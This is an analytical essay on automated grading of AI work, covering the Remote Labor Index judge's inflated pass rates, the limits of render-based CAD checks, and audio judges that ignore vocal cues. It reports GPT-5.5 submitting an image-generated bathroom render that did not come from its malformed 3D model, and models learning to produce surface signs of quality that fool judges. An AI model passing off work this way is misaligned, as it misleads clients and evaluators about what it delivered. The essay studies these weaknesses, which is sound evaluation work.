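The close match on the older systems doesn't show that the judge graded those systems' individual projects accurately, because the Center chose the threshold to produce that match. A judge that passed 3.3% of deliverables at random would have achieved it too.

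Statistical correction would not have fixed the result either. Any values of s and f that fit the totals for the older systems give GPT-5.5 a corrected rate of about 18% or more. If s were 90%, for example, f on the older systems would be about 0.3% and GPT-5.5's corrected rate would be 19.6%, even further from the human figure of 6.25%. Correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on new work as on the calibration work, and here it did not.

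The judge did much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but cannot measure how much work a model can do.

Even the first half of that conclusion needs qualification. Human graders passed Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times as often as the older systems, while the judge passed it about six times as often. Anyone using the judge to track progress would have correctly seen improvement but greatly overestimated its speed. The two new models also ranked close together. The judge put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by two projects, while the human graders put it ahead by five.

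### A render that did not come from the model

One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how a judge could go wrong on such work. The client had supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. Software normally calculates a render from a 3D model, so the picture should show the same room as the model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a malformed, untextured arrangement of shapes.

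In the earlier examples, the pictures left out part of the artifact, such as the inside of a bracket. This picture did not come from the artifact at all, so it could look perfect whatever state the model was in. A judge that saw only the picture would have no reason to reject the model, but a client who opened the file to move the bathtub would immediately find any problems.

The Center uses the case to illustrate the judge's weakness but does not report the judge's verdict on this project. Human graders had some preparation for it, because the training material that Mazeika and colleagues gave them in 2025 warned of inconsistencies between files in the same deliverable. In the review of that year's failures, 14.8% of deliverables had inconsistencies of some kind.

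Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, already checks for this kind of substitution automatically in an animation task. The agent submits a Blender file, which contains the animated 3D figure, and a preview video. The grader renders the animation again from the Blender file and uses a vision model to check whether the new video matches the submitted one. The same approach would probably have exposed the substitution in the bathroom case. Software would render the delivered 3D model from the same viewpoint as the submitted picture, and a judge could compare the two pictures without knowing how to use architectural software.

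### Why did the judge overshoot?

The Center for AI Safety attributes the AI judge's errors to its poor software skills. To inspect a project properly, the judge has to open it in the right professional application and operate that application well, which is what current agents do worst. The Center thinks an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the AI systems it grades. The bathroom case fits this explanation, because finding the fake requires inspecting the geometry.

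But poor skills alone do not explain why the overshoot appeared when it did. The same judge, with the same skills, had a false-pass rate of at most about 3% on the older systems' work, so something about the work must also have changed.

The most likely change is that failures had become more convincing. A judge can reject a corrupted file or an eight-second video without knowing how to use CAD software, but spotting more recent failures can require training. In another project, the client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model that was not part of the judge's test, produced a far better ring than earlier systems had, but the Center still considered it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded.

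The newer models also had a better setup, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and an AI critic that sent work back for revision until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Either the better models or the better setup could have removed the obvious faults and left the hidden ones, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

A third possible explanation, which overlaps with the second, is that the threshold did not transfer. Suppose the judge's scores for failing deliverables follow a bell curve. A threshold that only 3% of them exceed lies about 1.9 standard deviations above their average. If failing deliverables then came to look somewhat better, raising their average score by 0.7 standard deviations, about 12% would exceed the same threshold, enough to produce the false-pass rate in the table.

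The Center found similar inflation across the range of thresholds it considered reasonable, so its choice within that range does not explain the result. A much stricter threshold might still have lowered the pass rate, but it would have separated good work from bad only if GPT-5.5's 15 acceptable deliverables had the highest scores. If failing deliverables scored just as high, a stricter threshold would have rejected good and bad work together, and the total could have been right only by accident. The Center published totals but not scores for each project, so outsiders cannot tell which was the case.

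Two other explanations look weaker. The human graders may have been too strict, especially if they spent only a few minutes on work that deserved longer. But even if they wrongly rejected 5.8% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, the upper limit from the 2025 recheck, its true pass rate would be about 12%, still well below the judge's 17.9%. That limit comes from weaker work, so it may not hold exactly for newer models. The judge might also have favored output from its own model family. The Center does not name the judge's model, but favoring one family would not explain why the judge overestimated the pass rates of both an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model.

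On balance, the evidence suggests that the judge inspected files poorly and that the newer models' failures looked more convincing, which together led to the threshold problem. The judge probably relied on signs of quality that were informative for the older systems, but the newer models had learned to produce those signs more often than acceptable work. Giving the judge better software skills would address the cause, and some agentic judges on other benchmarks agree closely with experts.

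Until such a judge exists for the Index, human graders could still use this one to save effort. If they examined only the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge passed, they would remove the false passes with less than a fifth of the usual number of assessments. They would also need to check a sample of the rejections, because they would otherwise miss any good work among them.

### Where the scores stand now

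The human-graded scores have risen quickly since the Index appeared in late 2025. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard ranked Fable 5 first with 15.8%, and the Center gives the same figure. Early coverage in Clark (2026), *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1%.

According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the early score of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5. That score corresponds to 35 passes, and it would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to about 38 passes out of 240, which suggests that graders finished the set and passed three more projects. The difference between the two published scores is much smaller than the automated judge's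 errors.

Scores have since risen much higher. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, reached 41.3%. Opus 5.5 reached about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. These scores are for individual projects, not whole jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in the Index and in GDPval are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI can take over an entire profession.

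The Index's rules call for human graders, though Hinchcliffe does not say who graded the November results. The choice of grader would affect a score of this size less than it affected GPT-5.5's. A judge that passed all good work and 12.4% of failing work would report 41.3% for a model whose true pass rate was 33%. That is about a quarter too high, whereas GPT-5.5's reported score was nearly three times the true rate. This estimate assumes that the false-pass rate has not changed since July, but the rate had risen at least fourfold between the older systems and GPT-5.5.

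## What do pictures of a CAD model leave out?

The bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 delivered was not made from its 3D model, so it showed nothing about the 3D model. Most judges of CAD work receive a better picture, which software renders from the file itself. This render shows the visible surfaces accurately but leaves out much of what an engineer needs from the file.

### From the file to the picture

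The core of most CAD files is the B-rep, which records a solid's exact faces, edges and vertices and how they connect. *Towards Valid B-Rep Generation* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers need this structure to edit a part, simulate it or machine it precisely.

Many files also hold parameters, named dimensions that control the shape. If an engineer changes a plate's width from 100 to 120 mm, holes near the edges should move with them. An assembly file records which parts connect and how they can move, so that a lid turns on its hinge and a drawer slides.

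Converting the file to a mesh discards the parameters and the exact curved surfaces, but it keeps the shape almost unchanged, and software can still slice the mesh to show its interior.

A render shows only surfaces that face the camera with nothing in front of them, and it has no scale unless someone adds one. If the camera moves back to fit the part in the frame, a plate twice as large gives the same picture. Small errors are also hard to see. Each of the three views in *CADSmith* is 800 pixels wide, so a plate 100 mm long gets at most 8 pixels per mm, and a hole 0.1 mm out of place moves by less than one pixel.

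A program that opens the B-rep can check whether it describes a valid solid. The check Wu and colleagues use requires that the surface close completely, that every edge join exactly two faces, and that no face's outline cross itself. They warn that a model can pass and still be impossible to manufacture or useless for its purpose. For example, a plate that is missing all its holes is still a valid solid.

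### A plate whose holes stop short

Suppose a customer needs a 100 × 60 × 10 mm plate with four holes, each 6 mm wide, that go all the way through. The generator instead makes four pockets, each 9 mm deep, which leaves 1 mm of metal at the bottom, so bolts can't pass through.

An outline drawing from above shows a rectangle with four circles in both cases. A tilted view can also fail. If the camera looks down at 35 degrees, as in one of CADSmith's views, a line of sight drops only about 4 mm while crossing a 6 mm hole, so it hits the side wall before reaching the bottom. A shaded picture from directly above might reveal the pockets, because it would show metal where the background should be, but the judge would have to notice four small patches of the wrong color. The fault is obvious in a view from below.

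Exact measurements catch the fault only if they are the right ones:

| Measurement | Correct plate | Plate with pockets | Reveals the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | 100 × 60 × 10 mm | 100 × 60 × 10 mm | No |
| Volume | 58,869 mm³ | 58,982 mm³ | Only if the tolerance is below 0.2% |
| Cylindrical faces | 4 | 4 | No |
| Hole diameter | 6 mm | 6 mm | No |
| Total number of faces | 10 | 14 | Yes |
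| Hole depth | 10 mm | 9 mm | Yes |
| Passages through the plate | 4 | 0 | Yes |

A program that counted the holes and measured their diameters would pass this plate. GPT-5.5 made this kind of error on a benchmark described in *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It typically produced the right number of holes with close to the right diameter, but in some designs the holes were too shallow.

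Now suppose the holes are correct but the plate has a sealed 20 × 20 × 2 mm cavity inside. As with the hollow brackets, no exterior view would show it. The cavity removes 800 mm³, or 1.4% of the volume, so the plate would also pass a volume check with a 2% tolerance. A cross-section would show the cavity, as would the engineering drawings that Dong and colleagues give their vision judge, because those drawings mark hidden edges with dashed lines.

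Software can also find both faults by counting. *CAD-from-Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores parts that AI agents rebuild from engineering drawings, using a program that counts the separate pieces, the passages through the solid and the enclosed voids. The correct plate has one piece, four passages and no voids. The pockets reduce the passages to zero, and the cavity raises the voids to one. The program also checks that "keep-out" regions are empty. If a keep-out region ran the full length of each hole, the program would detect the last millimeter of metal.

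Even so, a developer could misread the final score. It weights overall shape at 40%, regions such as these at 40% and the counts at 20%, so the plate with pockets would still earn nearly all the marks for overall shape. The best agent, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 0.891 on 44 reconstruction tasks. That average measures how closely its parts matched the originals, not how many were usable.

### A close match can still fail

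Researchers have most often graded CAD models by their distance from a reference shape, usually the Chamfer distance. Software scatters points over the surfaces of both shapes, finds the nearest point on the other shape for each one, squares that distance and averages the results. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, write it for point sets P and Q as

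CD(P, Q) = mean over P of (distance to nearest point in Q)² + mean over Q of (distance to nearest point in P)².

Identical shapes should score zero, and a larger number means a worse match. Some versions average the two halves instead of adding them. Unlike a picture, the measure covers hidden surfaces if the software places points on them too.

The blocked holes barely affect the Chamfer distance. With perfect sampling, the plate with pockets is about 0.02 mm² from the correct plate, because only about 1% of its surface is out of place and none of that is more than 3 mm from a correct surface. But with 10,000 random points per shape, as CADSmith uses, two samples of the *same* correct plate would score about 1 mm² because the points land in different places. Any practical threshold that accepts the correct plate would therefore also accept the plate with pockets. Intersection over union,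 another common measure, divides the volume that two shapes share by the volume that they cover together. The plate with pockets scores 99.8%.

The measure can also give good work a low score. A request for "a plate with four mounting holes" leaves the position of the holes to the designer, so a sensible plate could be far from the reference. Dong and colleagues note that a chair that works can score badly, and that a chair can closely resemble the reference even though its parts do not connect properly. Mila's *Improving CAD design with LLMs* also warns that distances between sets of points miss critical structural flaws.

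Average scores can also mislead, as *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* describes. Software can compute a Chamfer distance only for programs that produce a shape, so researchers usually leave failures out of the average and report them separately. A generator that crashes on every difficult part may then get a better average than one that produces a shape for all of them.

### Testing the solid directly

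CADTests replace the reference shape with a list of requirements. Each test is a short program that queries the B-rep and returns pass or fail, and a CAD model succeeds only if it passes every test for its prompt. The tests can count faces, measure distances, check whether a point lies inside the solid, find what a line through it hits, and tell a through-hole from a pocket. In one example, a disc was supposed to have four holes, but they broke through its rim and became open slots. The test required five cylindrical faces, one for the disc and four for the holes, but the model had eight.

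A language model wrote the tests, so they had to be checked. For each part, another model made "mutants", which are copies of a correct design with a deliberate fault. The plate with pockets would be a good mutant of the correct plate. If a mutant passed every test, the first model received a description of the fault and revised the tests, for up to four rounds. The finished benchmark has 5,937 tests for 200 parts, and each part has one vague and one detailed prompt.

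*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* reports that the tests caught 79% of new mutants, or deliberate faults, for detailed prompts and 73% for vague ones. These mutants had not been used to revise the tests. A generator's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to catch, but a CAD model that passes every test could still be wrong.

*CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests parts in stages. The program must first run and produce a solid that is still valid after being saved and reopened. The solid must then have the right dimensions and features and satisfy general manufacturing rules, such as walls at least 1 mm thick and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. The plate with pockets satisfies both rules, with exactly 1 mm of metal under each pocket. It would fail only a requirement specific to this plate, that its holes go all the way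 through.

Two of these benchmarks and MUSE, which tests objects made of several parts, report how many models pass the easy check and then fail a harder one:

| Benchmark | Generator | Passed the easy check | Then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, CADEngBench | Eight models, 2,400 attempts | 1,030 valid solids | 598 (58%) broke a requirement |
| *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, detailed prompts | 200 of 200 ran | 84 (42%) failed a test |
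| Dong and colleagues, MUSE | GPT-6 Astra | 105 of 106 ran | 44 (42%) failed a check |

A grader that passed every CAD model that ran would therefore have been wrong about at least two fifths of them. These numbers do not show how many of the faulty models a judge would have passed after seeing a picture, since some of the faults were surely visible. The generators in CADEngBench are also older AI models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had only one try per part. But GPT-6 Astra is recent, and it still failed on many of the designs even though its programs almost never crashed.

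A solid can also be correct as delivered but break when someone edits it. Singh and colleagues change one parameter in each CADEngBench program, rebuild the part at several settings, and check that only the intended features move. In one generated part, the parameter for the radius of a flange also changed a cone and the circle of bolt holes. The part looked reasonable, but at the smallest radius its calculated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 for the reference design. No picture of the delivered part could show this fault, because it appears only when the radius changes. The best of the eight models passed the parameter test on 41% of the parts the researchers could score.

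In an assembly, two parts may each be correct but not fit together. MUSE calculates the clearance between a rectangular peg and its slot by subtracting the peg's width from the slot's, then compares the result with the reference. GPT-5.5 was second only to GPT-6 Astra at identifying the type of joint, but its clearances were off by 0.475 mm on average, the largest error reported. That is enough to make a tight joint loose or impossible to assemble. MiniMax M2.7 had the smallest error, 0.2 mm. However, Dong and colleagues measured only the joints that their software could detect, and this weaker model may have produced only simple ones.

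### Do vision judges agree with people?

MUSE also uses a vision judge for questions that are hard to turn into measurements. The judge receives engineering drawings and the design's specification, and scores whether the object has the structures it needs for its purpose and whether it looks stable. To check the judge, Dong and colleagues had four people rate rendered outputs for 20 designs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores correlated with theirs at 0.842 for whole designs and 0.718 for individual questions.

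These figures are encouraging, but they come from only 20 designs, so a measured correlation of 0.842 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.94. The older GPT-4o reached 0.819 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.768, but the sample is too small to show which of the three is the best judge. As in *Text2CAD-Bench*, the people worked from renders, so their agreement with the judge is no evidence about faults that the renders don't show.

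The judge's verdicts were also much more favorable than the complete set of checks. The judge, which was not asked to measure clearances, found 92 of GPT-6 Astra's 106 designs functional, but only 61 passed every check, so at least 31 designs that looked functional failed another check. A developer who used only the visual verdict would have reported a pass rate of 87% instead of 58%.

*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* reports a larger comparison, in which five experts judged whether 125 generated models matched their prompts. The researchers then paired models that most of the experts had accepted with models that most had rejected, and counted how often each automatic measure scored the accepted one higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Chamfer distance, a crude measure, was right 67% of the time, a vision judge 68% and CADTests 85%. The vision judge came from earlier work,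 and a current model might do better. The experts themselves agreed only moderately, so even a perfect measure could not have matched them all.

### When the picture catches what the numbers miss

An experiment in *CADSmith* suggests that a judge still needs pictures even when it has exact measurements. CADSmith is a system in which one model writes a CAD program, a stronger model judges the result, and the system revises the program until the judge accepts it or five rounds have passed. The researchers removed the three-view image from the judge's evidence, changed nothing else, and reran all 100 parts in their benchmark.

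On the 25 hardest parts, the mean Chamfer distance rose from 1.42 to 49.68 mm². The judge still had the volume, the overall size, the center of mass and the number of faces, edges and vertices. It accepted parts with plausible measurements but badly wrong shapes.

A few very bad parts probably account for most of the increase. The *median* Chamfer distance across all 100 parts was 0.48 with or without the image, so the typical part hardly changed. The researchers describe the results on the 75 easier parts as comparable, but their published averages imply that the mean for those parts also rose, from about 0.5 to nearly 8, apparently because of a few very bad parts again. The paper reports only one set of results per configuration, so chance may have affected the size of the gap.

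The measurements in this experiment were exact but few. They did not directly measure where a hole was or whether an arm pointed the right way, and a wrong shape can have nearly the right volume and overall size. A full set of tests for each part might have caught the same serious faults without a picture, but someone would have had to think of those tests in advance. An image lets a judge notice a fault that nobody anticipated, such as a handle on the wrong side.

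In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, by contrast, images hardly helped. GPT-5.2 received four views of its own work while revising it, and its pass rate on detailed prompts rose from 48.0% to 48.5%. The two studies used different measures, which may explain much of the difference in their results. Correcting a grossly wrong shape greatly reduces the Chamfer distance, but the part still fails a strict test if one dimension remains slightly off. The generator also received the images itself in this study, while a separate, stronger judge received them in the other.

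Even with the image, CADSmith's judge missed narrow gaps between the arms and central hub of a small drone's frame, and passed it. The gaps barely showed in the three views. The frame and the reference overlapped in 98.5% of their combined volume, so the frame also scored well on the usual measures. If the gaps separated the arms completely, counting the pieces would have revealed the fault.

### More views and x-rays

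Son and colleagues try to show more of a CAD model by using 21 pictures. Twelve show the outside from different directions, six are close-ups of small features, and three are "x-ray" views that make the material translucent to reveal internal surfaces. The AI model also receives measured dimensions and hole positions, and can revise its design before submitting it.

For the plate, a view from below would show that the holes are blocked, and an x-ray view from the side would show the bottom of each pocket and the sealed cavity. But surfaces overlap in a translucent picture of a complicated part and can be hard to read, even though Son and colleagues say that their views leave no external surface or internal mating face hidden. Even when a thin wall is visible, an AI model may not be able to distinguish a thickness of 1.0 mm from 0.8 mm.

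They tested the method on 50 engineering briefs, each with a list of physical and geometric requirements. With the 21 views, GPT-5.5 satisfied 29.3% of the requirements on average, up from 19.4% without them. The benefit varied by model. The average gain for the two GPT models was 6.3 percentage points, so GPT-5.4 gained less than 3. Claude models had smaller or mixed gains when the task was to reproduce a reference shape.

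### What a correct shape does not settle

A part can match its drawing exactly and still break. Engineers predict this with finite element analysis, in which software divides a part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how they bend and where stress builds up. Singh and colleagues include such an analysis in CADEngBench and found that 554 of 1,809 attempts completed the simulation but violated an engineering limit or disagreed with the reference design. The software itself failed only 5 times. Completing a simulation therefore doesn't prove that a part is sound, and neither does running a CAD program to the end.

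Son and colleagues collected 50 design briefs, and none of the 400 first attempts by GPT and Claude models met all the requirements. After repeated feedback from the analysis, GPT-5.5 met every requirement on nine of the briefs. Four of the nine successful repairs were partly visible and five were not visible at all, though three of those five mostly corrected missing or mislabeled data. One of the other two was to a spacecraft panel, which kept nearly the same outline while its mass per square meter fell from about 70 kg to 4.2 kg. The researchers note that a judge working from renders would probably have missed the original error.

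These analyses have limits too. CADEngBench assigns each part a material and a load, because the part's purpose is often missing from the original files. A bracket that passes under the assigned load could fail under the load it has to carry in use. The simulations also leave out buckling, heat and contact between parts.

Whether a part can be manufactured depends on more than its finished shape. If a tall wall stands right beside one of the plate's holes, a drill may have no room to reach the hole, even if its diameter, depth and position are correct. CADEngBench's rules on wall thickness and hole size would not detect this problem, and Singh and colleagues say that the rules do not certify a part as manufacturable. The simulated machining in Agents' Last Exam would detect some collisions between the tool and the part.

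Assembly order is a similar problem. A shelf may fit between two walls in the finished model but be impossible to insert once the walls are fixed, because a lip on each wall blocks the way. MUSE, by Dong and colleagues, checks only the finished arrangement. Testing the order would require software that moves each part into place and checks for collisions along the way, which MUSE doesn't include. Nobody has manufactured or assembled its reference designs either, so a perfect match shows only that a model matches an untested design.

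## Does a judge that receives audio use what it hears?

A transcript of a recording, much like a render of a CAD model, keeps the part that is easiest to inspect and drops much of the rest. Many judges of spoken work receive only a transcript. Others are audio-language models, which receive the recording itself. But in tests that keep the words fixed and change only the voice, these models often do little better than a judge that reads the transcript.

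### What a transcript leaves out

In the usual pipeline, speech recognition software turns the recording into text, and an ordinary language model grades the text. This is cheap and works well enough when only the content of the speech matters. But a plain transcript doesn't show tone of voice, speed, the length of pauses, which words the speaker stressed, or background sounds such as a barking dog. Mispronunciations often disappear too, because the software transcribes the intended word. If a client orders a calm bedtime story and the generator delivers a shouted one, the transcript is the same as for a calm reading.

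Transcription also loses some of the words. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) measured how this affects judges that screen conversations for harmful speech. They took 100 harmless synthetic dialogues and replaced one turn at a time with a harmful one, covering eight kinds of harm at five levels of severity, producing 24,000 dialogues. Each judge gave every dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1. The researchers measured detection by how far the average score fell below that of the harmless originals, using the smallest drop among the five severity levels. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only judge, that drop was 0.457 with the exact words and about 0.28 with transcripts from Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model.

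Those transcripts were accurate by ordinary standards. In the harmful turns, the larger version of Whisper got about 2% of the words wrong and the smaller version about 5%, yet the judge did equally badly with both. Ivry and Watanabe think most of the evidence of harm is in a few words, so a single misheard threat matters more than many misheard pronouns. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcript is good enough to grade from.

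### Letting the judge listen

An audio-language model typically processes a recording in three steps. An encoder turns the sound into a sequence of numerical vectors, an adapter converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the verdict. The first two steps can lose detail. MERaLiON, one of the models Ivry and Watanabe tested, compresses its audio fifteenfold before the language model receives it. Some encoders also began as speech recognition systems, whose training rewards preserving words. The data-processing inequality applies inside the model as well, so the language model cannot recover what the encoder has dropped.

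*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares judges that listen with judges that read. It tests AI assistants in spoken conversations, covering content, tone of voice and background sound. When audio-language models judged the raw recordings, their rankings on non-verbal qualities barely correlated with human rankings (0.10 for GPT-4o Realtime and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). When a judge read transcripts with written notes of cues such as laughter, the correlation was 0.88–0.89.

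This comparison changes both the input and the judge, because a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the annotated transcripts. The result for raw audio also depends on the grading method. In one part of the benchmark, judges compare two assistants head to head, and in another they check one conversation at a time against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria. The published scores on those criteria for background sound cover ten AI systems and a human baseline, and both audio judges' scores correlate with human graders' scores at about 0.77. Much of that correlation comes from three weak systems that both people and judges placed at the bottom. Among the other eight participants, it is only about 0.4. Some of the criteria concern grammar and relevance, so a judge could have recognized the weak systems from their words.

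The high correlation for annotated transcripts also depends on who writes the annotations. In MTalk-Bench, two annotators added the cues to the written dialogues before anyone recorded them, and a third settled disagreements. Native English speakers then performed the users' lines to match the cues. In the first round, reviewers rejected 42 of 270 recordings for not expressing the intended emotion. The annotations of the users' speech are therefore reliable, because people made the recordings match them.

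A generator's new recording has no such guarantee. If a person listens to it and writes the annotations, the language model only applies a rubric to that person's notes. Another audio model could write the annotations, but any mistakes in them would carry over into the judge's grades. An instruction such as "speak warmly" in the generator's script shows the intended tone, but it doesn't show that the recording has that tone, just as an agent's message that a flange is finished doesn't show that it is.

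Annotations also limit what the judge can detect. The word "laughs" does not distinguish a warm laugh from a mocking one, and the judge cannot take into account an awkward pause that nobody marked.

### The same words in two voices

A low correlation with human rankings does not show whether a judge failed to hear a cue or heard it and ignored it. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, designed "counterfactual audits" to separate these possibilities. (Paralinguistic evidence is whatever a voice conveys apart from the words.)

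Each item in the audit has two recordings of the same words and two possible replies. For example, a user might say "I got my results back today", sounding delighted in one recording and crushed in the other. One reply suits the delighted user and the other the crushed one, but neither names the emotion.

In the pairwise test, the judge hears one recording and picks the better reply, then does the same separately for the other recording. A judge that ignores the voice has the same information both times, so if it always picks the same reply for both recordings, it will be right exactly half the time.

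In the matching test, the judge hears both recordings and assigns each reply to one of them. Real grading doesn't work like this, because a user speaks only once, but the test shows whether the judge can hear the difference between the voices when it has to compare them.

A harder set of items uses whole conversations, averaging about ten turns. The words are again identical in both versions, but the user starts to sound frustrated at a different point in each. The right reply addresses whatever went wrong just before the user's tone changed.

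The table shows accuracy when the instructions told the judge what to listen for. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Single sentence, matching | Single sentence, pairwise | Conversation, matching | Conversation, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.0% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.1% | 58.7% | 79.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 49.2% |
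| Median person | – | 63% | – | 90% |

Without the hint to focus on emotion and voice, Gemini 3 Pro's 65.3% dropped to 55.2%.

Matching is easier because the judge can compare the two voices. A standard model of perception, which treats the judge's impression of a voice as a number with some random error, gives a rough estimate of how much easier. In the matching test the judge compares two numbers, and in the pairwise test it compares one number with a cutoff. If the errors follow a bell curve and the cutoff is in the right place, a judge that scores 91.0% at matching should score about 83% on the pairwise test. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 65.3%. Its cutoff may have been in the wrong place, since it had no reference for how the speaker normally sounds, or it may often have ignored the voice.

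### Where the judgment fails

Miller and colleagues used three probes to find out where each judge went wrong:

- **Perception:** the judge hears the recording and names the user's emotion.
- **Response choice:** the judge reads a written statement of the emotion and picks the better reply.
- **Final judgment:** the judge takes the ordinary pairwise test.

A judge that fails only the first and last probes can identify the reply that suits an angry user but does not recognize the anger. A judge that fails only the last probe can do both but still picks the wrong reply.

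On 19% of the single-sentence items, Gemini 3 Pro passed the first two probes but failed the final judgment. That is 26% of the items on which it passed the first two probes. Since a guess is right half the time, it may have been guessing on about half of the items in that group. In these failures it didn't use evidence it had, like the grader that overlooked stray brackets in Fetanat's broken code. GPT-4o more often failed at the first probe, and it passed all three on only 37% of the items. A better prompt might help Gemini 3 Pro use what it hears, but GPT-4o would first need to detect more of what is in the audio.

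On the conversations, even Gemini 3 Pro passed all three probes only 31% of the time. This figure may slightly understate the model's ability, because the perception probe required it to identify the user's emotion at every turn, while the reply depends mainly on when the emotion changed.

On the single sentences, seven students scored between 54% and 72%, and one of the paper's authors scored 100% on 25 items. Gemini 3 Pro therefore did about as well as a typical listener. The answer key gives the emotion that the researchers requested from a speech synthesizer, and the students could not always hear it, so a judge that disagrees with the key is not necessarily worse than a human grader.

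The conversations are much stronger evidence against the judges. Each of the five people who took that test scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, while every model stayed close to 50%. People probably found the conversations easier because they could hear the user's normal tone and compare it with the changed one. The models could have made the same comparison but did not benefit from it.

Most of the recordings in the audit are synthetic. When the researchers replaced the synthetic single-sentence recordings with real human speech, each judge's pattern of passes and failures hardly changed. Using GPT instead of Gemini to write the emotional annotations for the conversations didn't change the ranking of the models. The audit included Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but no later Gemini models, which may do better.

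### Comparing two recordings

The audits test whether a reply suits the user's voice. Developers also use judges to compare generated voices, and *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,175 pairs of recordings. The judge had to say which recording better followed an instruction, such as to whisper or to stress a certain word, or call a tie. People were right 79.2% of the time on average, while the best of five judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.5% of the time. Gemini nearly matched people at telling which of two voices was faster (88.9% against 91.0%).

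Ties were a much bigger problem. When only one recording stressed the requested word, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right one 82.3% of the time. When neither did, it called a tie only 19.3% of the time and otherwise named a winner. A developer who counted those wins as successes would wrongly conclude that the generator had followed the instruction.

Jeon and colleagues also report that judges did poorly at comparing speaking styles when the two recordings contained different words. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83.8% when the words were the same to 36.6% when they differed, while people scored about 85% in both cases. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on the text. This matters in practice because two generators rarely produce the same sentence.

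However, ties probably explain much of the drop. Half of all the style pairs were ties. Another judge, SpeechJudge-7B, recognized fewer than 2% of those ties but still got 65.6% of the same-word pairs right, so most of the same-word pairs must have had a clear winner. If all of them did, the published totals imply that Gemini's accuracy on pairs with a clear winner fell only from 83.8% to about 74% when the words differed. The judges may rely partly on the text, but their failure to recognize ties looks like the larger problem.

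Ivry and Watanabe also tried giving judges both the recording and an exact transcript, and the benefit depended on the model. Qwen2-Audio put more pairs of severity levels in the right order (80.0%, up from 66.7%), but its detection of harm hardly changed. Audio Flamingo 3 detected harm equally well with and without the recording. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little whether it received text, sound or both. In the main comparison, no audio-language judge matched the detection score of the text-only Llama, which received the exact words. This result is less surprising because the researchers had written the harm into the words.

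To test whether judges respond to the voice itself, they also reversed the sound in 160-millisecond stretches, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves the overall rise and fall of the voice. The voice still had some effect in all three models tested this way. The clear effects were all negative, though, so the judges responded to the voice without getting better at detecting harm or judging its severity.

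### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

The most favorable evidence for audio judges comes from *AudioJudge*, by Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025). They collected 508 human judgments on 13 speech systems that had to follow spoken instructions, including requests for a particular accent, emotion or sound effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the recordings under three separate prompts, covering content, speech quality and expressiveness, and the majority verdict decided each comparison. The resulting ranking of the systems correlated at 0.91 with the human ranking.

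The same researchers found that individual verdicts could be close to guesses. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o Audio scored 46.0% at deciding whether two recordings pronounced a word the same way and 46.9% at deciding which speaker was faster. When the researchers played it the same pairs in both orders, it called the second speaker faster both times in 49.2% of cases.

Prompting with the two clips joined into a single recording raised accuracy on pronunciation to 66.0%, close to the 69.5% that people scored. The best method for speed reached 63.7%, compared with 77.8% for people. Jeon and colleagues also joined the clips but saw no substantial difference. GPT-4o Audio scored much higher for speed on their test, at 77.6%, possibly because the speeds in their recordings differed more.

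A ranking can be good even when the verdicts behind it are poor, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose one system is always better than another, and a judge recognizes this in 60% of comparisons, and its mistakes are independent. After 100 comparisons, it will rank the better system first about 97% of the time. Neither the ranking nor its correlation with human opinion would show that 40% of the verdicts were wrong. The automated judge of the Remote Labor Index similarly ranked AI systems well but badly overstated how much of their work was acceptable.

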